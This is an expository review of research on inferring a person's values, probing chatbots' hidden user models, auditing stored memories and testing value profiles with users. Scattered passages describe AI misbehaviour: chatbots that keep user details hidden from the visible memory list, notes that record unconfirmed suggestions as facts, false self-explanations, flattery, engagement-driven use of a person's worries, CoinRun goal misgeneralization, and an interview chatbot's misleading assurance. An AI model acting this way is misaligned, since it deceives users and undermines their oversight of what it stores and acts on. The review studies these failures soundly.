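Researchers have studied this problem mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the person takes, and usually assume the person tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is the best possible. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. This reward function is useless because a person who cares about nothing fits any evidence. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell added a rule favouring reward functions that make the observed behaviour clearly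 better than the alternatives. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't come from the evidence. For Ines, it would favour values that make her choices look clearly right, even if she thought the alternatives were nearly as good.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that a person's reward can be identified by observing her in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates. Their proof assumes that her choices are random in a known way, much like a logistic choice model with a known β.

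*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what several kinds of evidence leave undecided about a reward function, even with unlimited data and a correct response model. It calls a reward function partially identifiable when the evidence rules out some candidates but not all. Two of its results matter for value profiles.

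One thing responses leave undecided is how reward is divided between a goal and the steps toward it. Suppose Ines studies for an exam that she needs for a promotion. In one model, she gets all the reward from the promotion. In another, she gets some of it for passing the exam and correspondingly less for whatever she does next. Formally, each state s has a potential Φ(s), and the second reward function equals the first plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the weight she gives to the future. The extra terms cancel out over time, so both models predict the same behaviour.

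Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate gives the same result in the intended use. An assistant helping Ines plan her career can use either model, because the best plan is the same. A value profile has to distinguish the two models, because "she loves learning" and "she wants to get ahead" describe her differently, and perhaps only one is true. Evidence can therefore be good enough for acting on someone's behalf but too weak for describing their values.

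The other result, which Skalse and colleagues proved, is that a system that learns from demonstrations alone can end up with almost any reward for situations where actions have different consequences from before. Suppose Ines keeps volunteering for a project that succeeds half the time, and her behaviour shows that it is worth 5 to her on average. Success could be worth 10 to her and failure 0, or both could be worth 5 because she simply enjoys the work. If she then joins a firm where the project always succeeds, it would be worth 10 to her in the first case and still 5 in the second. The assistant can't tell from her behaviour in the old job which case is right.

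Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations here. If the assistant can ask Ines to compare any two short sequences of events, including a single success with a single failure, it can in theory recover the reward for everything that could happen to her. This works better if she makes mistakes in the way the logistic formula describes. If she never erred, her choices would reveal only which option she prefers. But because she chooses the worse option more often when the two are close in value, her error rate also shows how large the gap is.

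But this requires the assistant to know β and to ask each question many times, and Skalse and colleagues admit that real people may err in other ways. They also show that combining two kinds of evidence helps only if each can rule out something the other can't. They found that most of the kinds they studied leave similar things undecided.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

All these results assume that the system knows how a person's goals lead to her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all her habits of reasoning, including her biases. Together they produce her behaviour, which they write as π:

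p(R) = π

They then suppose that an observer knows Ines's behaviour perfectly, down to what she would do in every possible situation. Even so, any reward function fits, because for every R there is a planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour. Here are some of the pairs that fit Ines:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She values each thing she does for its own sake, and her planner always chooses what she values most at that moment.
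- She hates each thing she does, and her planner always chooses what she hates most.

The third pair is the second with both signs reversed, and reversing both signs works for any explanation. If planner p and reward R fit, then a planner that pursues the opposite of its goals fits equally well with the reward −R. The negative sensitivity in the trips example is a case of this.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish Ines's values from their exact opposite. The absurd pairs in the list are among the simplest explanations, because a program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce them.

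They also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than these, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. This is a conjecture, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the reversed pair is enough to support it. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply these.

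### What the person thought she was judging

An assumption about what a person believes when she gives feedback can help a system infer what she values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rated it well because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. A system that ignores what they believed would conclude that they like the hand to be in front of the ball, while one that accounts for their belief can correctly conclude that they like the hand to grasp it.

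Lang and Forré describe each situation by its features and assume that the person multiplies the value of each feature by how strongly she believes it is present, then adds up the results. Suppose Ines rates the changes her assistant makes to her calendar. She cares about saving time and keeping her evenings free, and she rates one change 5 because she believes it does both. The assistant then knows only that the two values add up to 5, which could be 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. If she gives a 3 to another change that she believes only saves time, the assistant can work out that saving time is worth 3 to her and free evenings 2.

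In general, the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about the cases she judges vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. This is a mathematical result rather than an experimental one, and it requires the system to know which features she considers and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of these features or beliefs. They show that a less exact model will do, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and they propose building such models from existing large AI models. Meeting this condition takes much less than full knowledge of her mind, but a system can't check from her ratings alone whether a model meets it.

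A person can approve a sentence in their value profile but understand it differently from how the software uses it. If Ines approves the sentence "your career generally comes before time with your family", she may take it as a remark about her timetable, while the software records it as a statement about her priorities.

### Whether the person's verdict can settle the matter

The assistant could ask Ines to decide between the remaining explanations, for example by telling her that she likes going on work trips and asking whether this is true. Her answer would be another response, so interpreting it would require a response model, just as interpreting her choices did.

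Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she likes the trips or that she would rather stay at home. If she likes them, she will say "yes" 90% of the time. How strongly a "yes" supports the idea that she likes them depends on how often she would say it if she would rather stay at home.

| Chance of a "yes" if she would rather stay at home | Probability that she likes the trips after a "yes" | After a "no" |
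|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, her verdict provides no evidence. In the middle row, a "no" is much stronger evidence than a "yes", because someone who agrees easily wouldn't object without a reason. The assistant can't tell from the verdict which row applies to Ines. That depends on whether she can tell how she feels about the trips and whether she reports it honestly.

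In principle, the verdict doesn't even rule out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define behaviour as everything a person does, including talking. If Ines says she likes the trips, perhaps she hates them and her planner makes her say the opposite. They also doubt that a person's own view of her rationality can serve as the missing assumption. In the research they cite, people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and some changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

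A good reply to the more extreme of these doubts is that people make assumptions about insight and honesty every day, and those assumptions mostly work. When a friend says she dreads a trip, we believe her unless we have a reason not to. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Since the evidence alone can't produce this agreement, people must share some assumptions, and a system could use the same ones.

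The assumptions can also be modest. Assuming that people accept a true description of themselves more often than its opposite is enough to make the reversed explanation less likely. For that explanation to be true in general, Ines would have to act against her values and then misreport them to her husband, friends and assistant for years. The proof that every explanation fits the evidence is no reason to find them all equally believable.

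But modest assumptions settle only easy cases. If Ines says that she loves her daughter, even a rough idea of her insight is enough to believe her. Whether her career slightly outweighs her family is harder to judge, and the answer depends on how much insight she has, which should be measured rather than assumed. Errors in her verdict may also have the same cause as errors in her choices. If she goes on trips because she is afraid of her manager, and her employer provides the assistant, the same fear may lead her to tell the assistant that she likes the trips. Her verdict then adds little evidence beyond her choices.

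A more specific question can help. Ines might agree that "career comes first" in any of the three cases in the table of work trips, since she goes on most of the trips in each. The assistant could instead ask whether she would still go if her manager didn't mind either way. If she can imagine that situation and is willing to answer frankly, the assistant can use her reply to tell the first case from the third, which it cannot do from her record of trips.

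## Whether the profile shown to the user is the one the system acts on

Suppose Ines approves the sentence "family comes before your career" in her profile. The next day she asks for help planning her week, and the assistant fills her evenings with work. The sentence may be true and her approval sincere, but the assistant based the plan on something else.

A system can represent a user in readable text, such as a value profile or the "memory" notes that many chatbots save between conversations. It can also represent the user in its language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes text. These numbers depend on everything in the conversation, and nobody can read them directly.

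Software usually passes a saved note to the language model by inserting it into the text the model processes. The note can influence the reply only through the model's activations, where whatever Ines has written that day may outweigh it. VISTA's steering vectors change the activations directly, without a note, so Ines has nothing to read.

### Finding a chatbot's internal estimate of its user

Researchers can look for such an estimate with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts one fact about the user, such as age, from the activations. They fit the formula on conversations where they already know that fact. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes to build a dashboard that showed people a chatbot's internal estimate of them. The team could also push the estimate towards a different group. In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), they found similar estimates in several openly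 available chatbots and reported that the estimates affected every chatbot's output.

The dashboard showed demographic attributes rather than values. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that a language model wrote the conversations used to train its probes, and mostly conveyed the user's identity through stereotypes. A probe trained on these conversations can't distinguish what a user has said about herself from what her hobbies suggest.

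Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce addressed a related problem in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). A chatbot's estimate of a user may be wrong, and a probe trained on the true facts will then miss the estimate the chatbot is using. They therefore defined a chatbot's "revealed belief" by what it does. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. A second language model read the answers and judged what each one implied about the user.

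They worked with two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and three sets of data:

| Dataset | What it contains | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | Computer-written pairs of an instruction that reveals a fact about the user and a question whose answer depends on that fact. It covers 80 attributes, with about 79,000 examples for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger | Training, with six attributes held back for testing |
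| SelfDescribe | Computer-written remarks that hint at the user's gender, country, occupation or religion, about 2,600 for each model | Testing |
| PRISM | Real conversations, with the participants' own survey answers about themselves | Testing |

For the first two sets, they kept only examples in which the model's answers showed that it had picked up the fact. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that answers questions about activations in plain words. The technique comes from an earlier paper, *LatentQA*, and works as follows:

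1. The original model processes an instruction, for example that the user exercises a few times a month, and then a question from the user about how many calories to eat.
2. The researchers copy the activations from the user's question only, so that the decoder can't simply look up the answer in the instruction.
3. They insert these activations into the decoder in place of a row of question marks, and ask how often the model thinks this user exercises.
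4. Training adjusts the decoder until its answers match the revealed belief.

On PRISM, the smaller model's decoder identified participants' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time, which is the better test of whether it detects what the chatbot believes rather than facts about the participant. For the larger model, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while asking directly gave the correct answer 26% of the time in free form and 6% as multiple choice. Since 47% accuracy is poor for an attribute with two common values, the comparison mainly shows how badly direct questions worked.

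Choi and colleagues say that their decoders often outperform asking the chatbot directly, but this is clearest for gender and for real conversations. They suggest that gender is more controversial for a chatbot to guess aloud. Asking the chatbot worked well for most other attributes, and sometimes worked better than the decoder for country, occupation and religion. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, that decoders trained further on the same data reveal information that models fail to report about themselves.

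### Changing the estimate to see whether behaviour changes

A decoder could read something that accompanies the chatbot's behaviour without causing it. To test for this, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then put the altered activations back into the chatbot and looked at what it wrote.

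This worked for most attributes with a decoder that read every layer. A decoder that read only a single middle layer had been about as accurate in the reading tests, but it failed here. Its answer changed to the new country, while the chatbot's behaviour changed much less. If such a decoder supplied Ines's profile, she could correct an entry and see the correction on her screen, but the assistant would behave much as before.

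Choi and colleagues also found small groups of neurons linked to France, India and South Korea. When they strengthened one of these groups, the chatbot became more likely to name the linked country as the user's. The decoders' answers shifted to match fairly closely, although their training had included no edits of this kind. This is good evidence that the decoders track a cause of the behaviour. Choi and colleagues add that it doesn't prove they have found the one true internal representation, which may not exist.

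Applying the method to values would be harder. The answer to a question about driving licences differs by country, but a sensible plan for Ines's week could look the same whether career or family comes first. Researchers would need questions whose answers clearly depend on which comes first, and would need to agree on what those answers are.

### When the user has said one thing and the network represents another

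Neplenbroek and colleagues tested what happens when a person's own description conflicts with other cues. They scripted 14,000 conversations. In many of them, the user first states an age group, gender, race or social class. The user then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. In some conversations, the topic is stereotypical of a different group, as when a man asks about clothing design. They trained their probes only on plain introductions, which avoids the problem with the dashboard's training data.

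When the later topics were neutral, all three chatbots tested largely kept the information the user had stated. When the topics clashed with it, Llama's activations indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Google's Gemma was affected for most groups. For non-binary users, for example, the probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the one they had named.

Asking "What is my gender?" rarely exposed this stereotyping, because the chatbots generally didn't name the stereotyped group. But when the user asked for a story or a recommendation, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers. If Gemma had been asked what it had gathered about the user, the resulting profile would have looked fine to the user, but the advice would still have been based on a stereotype rather than on the user. Asking a chatbot to explain its advice is no more reliable,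 since language models often give persuasive but false explanations.

The chatbots' estimate of a user's group seems easier to replace than to remove. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct it by pushing the activations towards the group the user had named. Each chatbot then rated that group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and often in all of them. They also tried pushing the activations towards "no information" for users who had named no group, but the chatbots then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

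### Saved notes that the user can't see

These experiments used small, older models whose activations anyone can inspect. Outsiders can study commercial chatbots only through their behaviour. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) studied five of them this way in June and July 2026. They invented two people, gave each 83 personal details about matters such as health, family and finances, and had them mention these details in ordinary conversations with the chatbots. Then they deleted the chats, so that only the saved memory remained. They asked each chatbot about every detail in turn and compared what it revealed with the list of memories that a user can open.

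| Chatbot | Details in the visible list | Details revealed by specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Average | 20.7% | 41.9% |

On average, users could see about half as many details as specific questions revealed. Asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed 22.9% on average, only slightly more than the list. It revealed more than the list for Gemini, Copilot and Replika, but less for ChatGPT and Claude. For ChatGPT, even the specific questions missed eight details that appeared in the list or in its general summary, so none of the three methods revealed every detail.

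Next, they also deleted the saved memory and waited 48 hours. When asked the same questions, Gemini then revealed none of the details and Claude almost none. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers, down from 35.0%, and Copilot in 23.8%, down from 24.8%. When the details had come from pasted documents, Copilot's figure after deletion was only 1.9%. The details were deliberately unusual, which makes lucky guesses less likely, although some, such as a promotion at work, are easy to guess. The test used two invented people on free accounts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the visible list and the stored details is large enough to matter.

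The audit concerned facts, and recalling a fact is different from acting on it. Still, if a chatbot keeps details that a user can't see, she can't assume that the profile she approved includes everything the chatbot has stored about her.

The notes themselves can also misrepresent what the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal assistants for their suggestions that the user had never acknowledged. Of the suggestions found in memory, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Suppose the assistant suggests that Ines apply for a promotion, and she changes the subject. Its memory may then say that she plans to apply, and the plan would count as evidence of ambition in a value profile based on that memory.

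### Correcting an entry

If a system lets users edit their profiles, correcting an entry should change how the system behaves. One way to achieve this is to make the system produce its output from the profile. Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* with LACE, a program that recommends reading material such as scientific papers. LACE describes each user by a small set of topics drawn from documents they have read, and ranks new documents by how well they match those topics. Users can add, rename or delete topics, or mark them as unwanted. In a user study, people improved their recommendations by making such edits.

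Even here, the user doesn't see everything that the ranking depends on. LACE attaches a list of numbers to each topic i, an average of the sentences in her documents weighted by how well they match the topic:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ sⱼ / Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ

Here sⱼ is a numerical representation of sentence j, and Qⱼᵢ is how strongly the sentence matches the topic. If Ines renames a topic, LACE recalculates the matches, so her edit has an effect. But two people with "childcare" in their profiles can get different recommendations because they have read different things about it.

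Chatbots that only receive a note offer less assurance that they will act on it. In interviews about AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant complained that "he still thinks I am very guarded", even when the participant spoke openly. Another had played out a story in which a pupil's grades improved over two years, but the companion went back to treating the character as a poor student. These two individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a correction test should catch such failures.

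*MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether stored notes affect the work of programs that write software. After each run, a separate branch of the conversation compares the full record with the notes the program received. It labels each note as having shaped the work, violated, not applicable, or having no visible effect. In one example, the program recorded an amount of money as 12.5, despite a stored rule to use cents. The user made the rule mandatory, and the program then recorded the amount as 1250 cents. A rule about cents is much easier to check than "family comes first", and the verdict that a note shaped the work is a language model's judgement. Running the same request with and without the note would give more direct evidence.

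A corrected entry may also leave traces. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed the stored numbers for a single exchange from a language model's memory of a conversation. The model revealed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was told to forget them. But a specially designed test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced what the model stored afterwards. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) reports a similar result. Hiding a record stopped every exact answer, but three queries about how likely the model rated possible answers still revealed a difference. Restarting from a saved point and replaying the conversation without the record removed the difference.

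Ines's assistant could have the same problem with its written notes. If the entry "career first" led it to save a note about evening courses, correcting the entry would leave that note in place. A strict test would compare the corrected assistant with one that had never stored the wrong entry.

### Describing someone's values and being guided by them

An assistant could have an accurate estimate of Ines's values in both its notes and its activations and still not serve those values. A good salesman knows what his customers care about and uses it to sell. A chatbot trained to keep people talking would do this better with an accurate estimate of how much Ines worries about her daughter. She could truthfully confirm the estimate without knowing what the chatbot uses it for.

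Any system that predicts people well probably needs some estimate of what they value. How it uses that estimate depends on its training. A probe can show that the information is present, and changing the activations can show that it affects behaviour, but neither shows that Ines would want that effect. Choi and colleagues give the example of flattery, where a model uses its estimate of a person's opinions to agree with her instead of correcting her. They suggest a rule of thumb that personalised behaviour is likely to be legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. This is a sensible standard, but applying it requires showing Ines what the assistant does as well as its description of her.

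One idea is to extract a model's estimate of what people value and use it as the goal when training another system. This remains speculative, because someone's country is much simpler to read out than her values. Training on the estimate also wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, a program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept running there when the coin was somewhere else. An assistant trained to put Ines's family first might likewise learn to keep her evenings free, and keep doing so after her husband starts working nights.

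### What a valid check requires

Ines's judgment of her profile applies to the assistant's working model of her only if the two are the same, or if someone has tested the link between them. Making them the same means building the assistant like LACE, so that its decisions have to go through entries she can read. But the assistant then can't use anything about her that the entries leave out, and someone would also need to check the hidden numbers behind each entry.

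Testers don't need to know what Ines values to check whether the assistant acts on the profile it shows her. They make two copies of the assistant, change "family first" to "career first" in one copy's profile, and give both the same requests. The change should affect some of these, such as planning a week or answering an invitation, but not others, such as converting a recipe to metric units. The testers repeat each request several times, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, and have people compare the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the plans don't differ between the copies, Ines's approval of that entry covers only its text, not how the assistant plans.

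If they do differ, the entry has an effect, but other things may too. The testers can look for these by keeping the profile fixed and changing other data, for example by removing a month of office chats. If the assistant's plans for Ines's week then change, it has been relying on something about her that her profile doesn't include.

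## Asking people to judge their own inferred profile

Even if Ines's assistant plans her week from the profile it shows her, she still has to decide whether the profile is right, and her answer depends partly on how the assistant asks. It could ask her to rate the profile, show her two profiles and ask which describes her better, or go through her profile with her line by line. Yun and colleagues tried all three with the same 20 people, using a procedure they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit.

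### A month of chats with Day

Participants chatted with Day, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day posed as a human friend. Its instructions were to bring up new topics, admit when it was bored, and never identify itself as an AI. On average, each participant sent 159 messages to the chatbot and spent 3.3 hours with it over 24 days.

Yun and colleagues are only partly right that any values in the chats should have come up naturally. Day's main instructions did not mention values, but before each conversation a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day. In one version of the prompt for this strategy, the researchers asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". An ordinary chatbot might therefore learn less in the same time.

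Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire, and each wrote three questions they would ask someone before deciding to be friends. Then, in an interview of about 90 minutes, they saw for the first time what the software had inferred from their chats.

### Rating a map of one's own conversations

Each interview began with a map of the topics the person had discussed. Gemini had found 2,207 topics in total, about 110 per person, ranging from work-life balance to cheap chicken recipes. Each map arranged the person's topics around six areas of life, such as work, leisure and other people. Colors showed how positive or negative the person had sounded, and clicking a topic opened the messages behind it.

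On average, participants rated the statement that the map accurately represented their values at 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 18 of the 20 agreed with it. But they could easily confirm only that they had talked about the things on the map. Someone who writes a lot about deadlines may love her job or dread it. The colors help a little to distinguish the two, but they don't show whether her career matters more to her than her family.

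Participants also noticed what the map left out. One remarked that if she kept telling Day about her job, its whole impression of her would come from her job. Another compared the map to the moon, which shows us only one side. People can say this and still agree that the map is accurate, if they mean accurate about what they told Day. It is also hard to say whether 3.95 is high, because nobody rated a map of someone else's chats.

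### Rating answers in one's own voice

The next task did include comparisons. Participants read answers to five questions: one about wealth and the duties of the wealthy, one about whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom, and the three they had written themselves. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four answers, playing four personas:

- the participant, as known from the chats;
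- the participant, as known only from the 19 value scores in the questionnaire;
- someone with random value scores;
- an invented opposite of the participant.

Participants rated each answer on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6 without knowing which persona had produced it. Yun and colleagues converted the average ratings into a percentage they call alignment, which is (average − 1) / 5 × 100.

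| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| From the questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The 77% means that the average rating was a little below 5 ("like me"). It is not the share of people who recognized themselves or the share of the content that was right. The random persona got 51% without any information about the participant, partly because its answers were agreeable and vague. The chats therefore account for at most 26 of the 77 points.

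By this measure, the 57-item questionnaire did nearly as well as a few hours of conversation. The difference of four percentage points is only 0.2 on the original scale, while individual ratings varied by more than a full point.

The comparison also lacks a persona based on another participant's chats. In the examples Yun and colleagues publish, the chat persona and the questionnaire persona both answer that wealth is a tool and that rich people should help others. Many students in their early twenties would call that "like me", so some of the 77% may come from describing a decent young person in general rather than the particular participant.

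The ratings reflect both what an answer claims and how it sounds. Yun and colleagues chose this because people in their pilot tests judged both at once, and they used participants' comments to separate the two afterwards. This can lower a rating unfairly. In one printed example, the opposite persona defends individual liberty in the tone of a company report ("I would posit that...") while the other three are casual, so a participant could reject that answer for its tone alone.

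People can give a high rating to an inference that is wrong about them if they think it was a fair guess. One participant wrote the question "What is your MBTI?", which refers to a popular personality test. The chat persona, Day, guessed an introverted type and received the highest possible rating, 6 out of 6. The participant said she was really an extrovert, but she thought the guess was fair because Day only knew her from a chatroom.

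Another participant gave a 6 to both the chat persona and its opposite on the same question, and explained that the two answers didn't contradict each other. This is reasonable, since most people can see something of themselves in two different opinions. But it is a problem for judging a value profile, which is supposed to show what a person puts first. Ines could rate both "she works hard for her career" and "she lives for her family" highly without telling the assistant which matters more to her.

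### Choosing between two charts

A forced choice avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 57 portraits on each participant's behalf, based on the chats, and the software drew the results as a chart of the 19 values. Participants then compared three pairs of unlabeled charts:

- the chart from their own questionnaire and its opposite;
- the chart inferred from their chats and its opposite;
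- the questionnaire chart and the inferred chart.

To make an opposite chart, the software flipped each score around the person's average, so a value two points above the average ended up two points below it. The two pairs with opposites were meant as a basic test of whether the charts made sense to people. Unfortunately, Yun and colleagues report only the result of the last pair. If several participants had mistaken an opposite chart for their own, their choice in the last pair would mean very little. Passing the test wouldn't prove much, because a chart can describe someone poorly and still be better than its exact opposite.

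In the last pair, 15 of the 20 chose the questionnaire chart. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. Among similar people, the true share who prefer that chart could be anywhere from just over half to almost 90%.

The questionnaire chart came from participants' own answers, so to some extent their choice shows only that they still agreed with those answers. Some who preferred the inferred chart blamed the questionnaire. One had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick middle answers, and that she would be more opinionated if she took it again. A third found that the software did best on questions where he had wanted to answer "it depends".

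A forced choice also doesn't show how good the chosen chart is. Someone who reluctantly picks the less bad of two charts counts the same as someone who is delighted with one. One participant felt torn because loyalty and reliability, which mattered to them, appeared in only one of the charts.

The two sets of scores agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. The software matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because "within one point" covers up to three of the six possible answers. Two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time.

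The share of estimates within one point rises further when nearly everyone gives similar answers. For independence of thought, the software came within one point 74.6% of the time. But its weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.01, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Its estimates reflected that people generally value thinking for themselves, but barely distinguished those who value it more from those who value it less. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). The software tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power.

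### Going through the answers one by one

After the blind comparisons, participants could open the software's reasoning for each of the 57 portraits and point out specific mistakes. The software had inferred that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. It gave a woman 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid shame, with 95% confidence, because she had written that she felt embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. Yun and colleagues conclude that the software had confused private feelings of shame with concern for one's public image.

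A rating of the whole chart would have hidden these errors. But the explanations could also persuade people to accept a mistake, most clearly in a case about national security. A doctoral student had rated the portrait of someone who cares about their country being secure and stable as a 5, "like me". He had never discussed the subject with Day, and the software gave him a 2, "not like me", with the explanation that he didn't really think about this. When he read it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

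The explanation's only evidence about him was his silence. People in a safe country can go years without thinking about its security and still care about it a great deal, as they would notice if someone threatened it. So he may have been right that he doesn't think about it, but that doesn't mean it is unimportant to him. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. The wording may have contributed, because the software wrote all its explanations in the first person, as though the participant were speaking.

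The participant may have been right to doubt his first answer. He told the interviewers that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better, and that his wish to be rich had shown up in his chats. He eventually decided that the software sometimes captured his real position better than his questionnaire did. But he had chosen the questionnaire chart in the blind comparison, before reading any explanations. His final verdict doesn't show whether the explanations gave him insight or wore down his confidence.

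The software had to give every portrait a score from 1 to 6, along with its confidence and evidence. It could report low confidence but could not leave a portrait blank. If it had been able to mark a portrait "we haven't talked about this", the student would have had no reason to reconsider.

The same portrait produced one of the study's most enthusiastic reactions. Another participant had also given it a 5, and the software chose the same rating based on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was struck by how precise it was. But across all participants, agreement on the security of society was barely better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.08. The match may well have been luck, which people can mistake for understanding when it comes with a good explanation.

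Participants changed their minds for other reasons as well. Two realized from the explanations that they had misunderstood some questions, which is good evidence against their original answers. A third had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, while the software gave her a 2. She accepted the lower score as fair because she does little to protect nature. But the portrait is about what is important to her, not what she does about it, so she had started to answer a different question.

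### How much the verdicts can support

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have values. Before the interviews, only 8 had said without reservation that reading a stranger's private messages would let them know that person well. The study may not have persuaded all 13, since some may already have believed that AI understands values. The question was also about AI in general, so a participant could agree after seeing a few clever inferences, even if her own chart was mostly wrong.

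Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment, and ask readers to treat participants' judgments as reports of their experience rather than as proof of accuracy. They also expect that the explanations made participants more accepting of their inferred profiles.

The sample also limits the results. Participants were between 20 and 29 years old, comfortable with technology, and recruited through the researchers' networks. Many were starting a degree or a career, or moving to another country. Since the software underestimated tradition, it might do worse with older or more religious people, who could be quicker to reject their charts.

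### Approving a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues tried their interviews on a much larger sample, chosen to match the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. In their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, participants answer a less personal question. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and told a GPT-4 chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

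If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked for a story from their life or about a person they admired. It used the answers to identify what the participant valued for its own sake, and wrote this up as a values card with a title, a short summary and a list. The participant could ask for changes before approving the card. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a card.

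A printed transcript shows that a person's approval can come with conditions. A woman first wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions, the chatbot showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She replied "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. The chatbot told her the card was about her personal values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. When it asked again whether she was satisfied, she said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

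The chatbot narrowed the question until she agreed, but the card's wording stayed the same and did not include her condition. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the project aims to combine people's cards into guidance for a model that many people use. Counting her as a "yes" leaves out her condition, which was the most important part of her answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues also merged similar cards. After each interview, the software compared the new card with the existing ones. If it found a match, it showed the participant the existing card, which came from someone else's interview. The 500 participants ended up with 85 different cards. When the researchers asked participants about these substitutions afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

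This is the closest the study comes to an endorsement rate for the cards, and it is high. It shows that people often accept a description written for someone else. They may share the value, as Klingefjord and colleagues intend, or the card may be general enough to suit almost anyone. Showing participants a card that the software considered a poor match would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

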